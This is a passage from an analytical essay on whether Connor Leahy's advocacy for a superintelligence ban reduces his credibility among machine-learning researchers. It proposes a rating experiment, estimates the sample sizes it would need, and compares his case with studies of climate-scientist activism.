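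An experiment to fill this gap would be easy to design. Researchers could read and rate a short technical argument under one of four descriptions of its author, who either still publishes or stopped three years ago, and either campaigns for a ban or does not. Their ratings would separate any credibility lost by campaigning from any lost by leaving research, since the two can't be separated in Leahy's own career.

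Finding enough participants would be harder. The same formula requires about 700 people in each group, or 1,400 in all, to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size that Thürmer and colleagues found for ordinary activism. At Armstrong and Adamson's response rate, that would mean about 23,000 invitations. An effect of 0.63, the size found for the arrested scientist's expertise, would need only about 80 participants and 1,300 invitations. If machine-learning researchers strongly penalise campaigners, a fairly cheap study could show it.

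### Applying the results to Leahy

Advocacy could affect a scientist's credibility more or less among peers than among the public. Someone who can't read a technical paper has to judge its author by signs such as neutrality, while a machine-learning researcher can read the GPT-NeoX-20B report and see what Leahy did. His campaigning should therefore affect researchers' judgment of him less. But researchers also share a reputation with him. If activism lowers trust in a whole field even slightly, as in the experiment with the arrested scientist, they have a reason to resent it that the public does not.

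Climate scientists are also more used to colleagues who advocate. *Actions speak louder than words* cites a survey in which 29 per cent of scientists had engaged in climate advocacy, 23 per cent had joined legal protests and 10 per cent had taken part in civil disobedience. Very few people who have trained language models have become full-time campaigners, so machine-learning researchers may find Leahy's choice stranger, and the tolerant ratings from British environmental scientists may not carry over to their field.

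Leahy also differs from the invented scientists because he has left research. Beall's Wilson was an internationally recognised expert, the activists in the 2026 experiments had been researchers for over a decade, and Alabrese's academics all had university posts. The closest to Leahy was probably the version of Wilson who worked as a television meteorologist. Alabrese and colleagues found that full professors and people at famous universities were more credible than junior academics and those at less famous universities. Leahy has neither advantage, and he has no current research to offset his campaigning. Going by these results, his credibility should be less protected than that of the invented scientists.

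The policy Leahy advocates, a ban on superintelligence, resembles compulsory flu shots more than tax rebates for solar panels because it is coercive and contested. It would also affect some of the raters directly. If Beall and colleagues are right that people resent proposals that affect them personally, Leahy should lose the most trust among researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, whose work a ban could make illegal, and less among those who study, say, medical images. This prediction is testable. The company employees who endorsed the Sanders bill are exceptions, but a few volunteers are weak evidence about the average researcher.

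How much the raters already know may matter as much as any of this. Wilson's readers had only a few lines about him, so one post or one policy made up most of what they knew. A researcher who worked with Leahy at EleutherAI has years of other evidence, so a television interview should change her opinion of his technical ability much less. Someone who first knew him as a campaigner is more like Wilson's readers, and may have had no earlier respect for him to lose.
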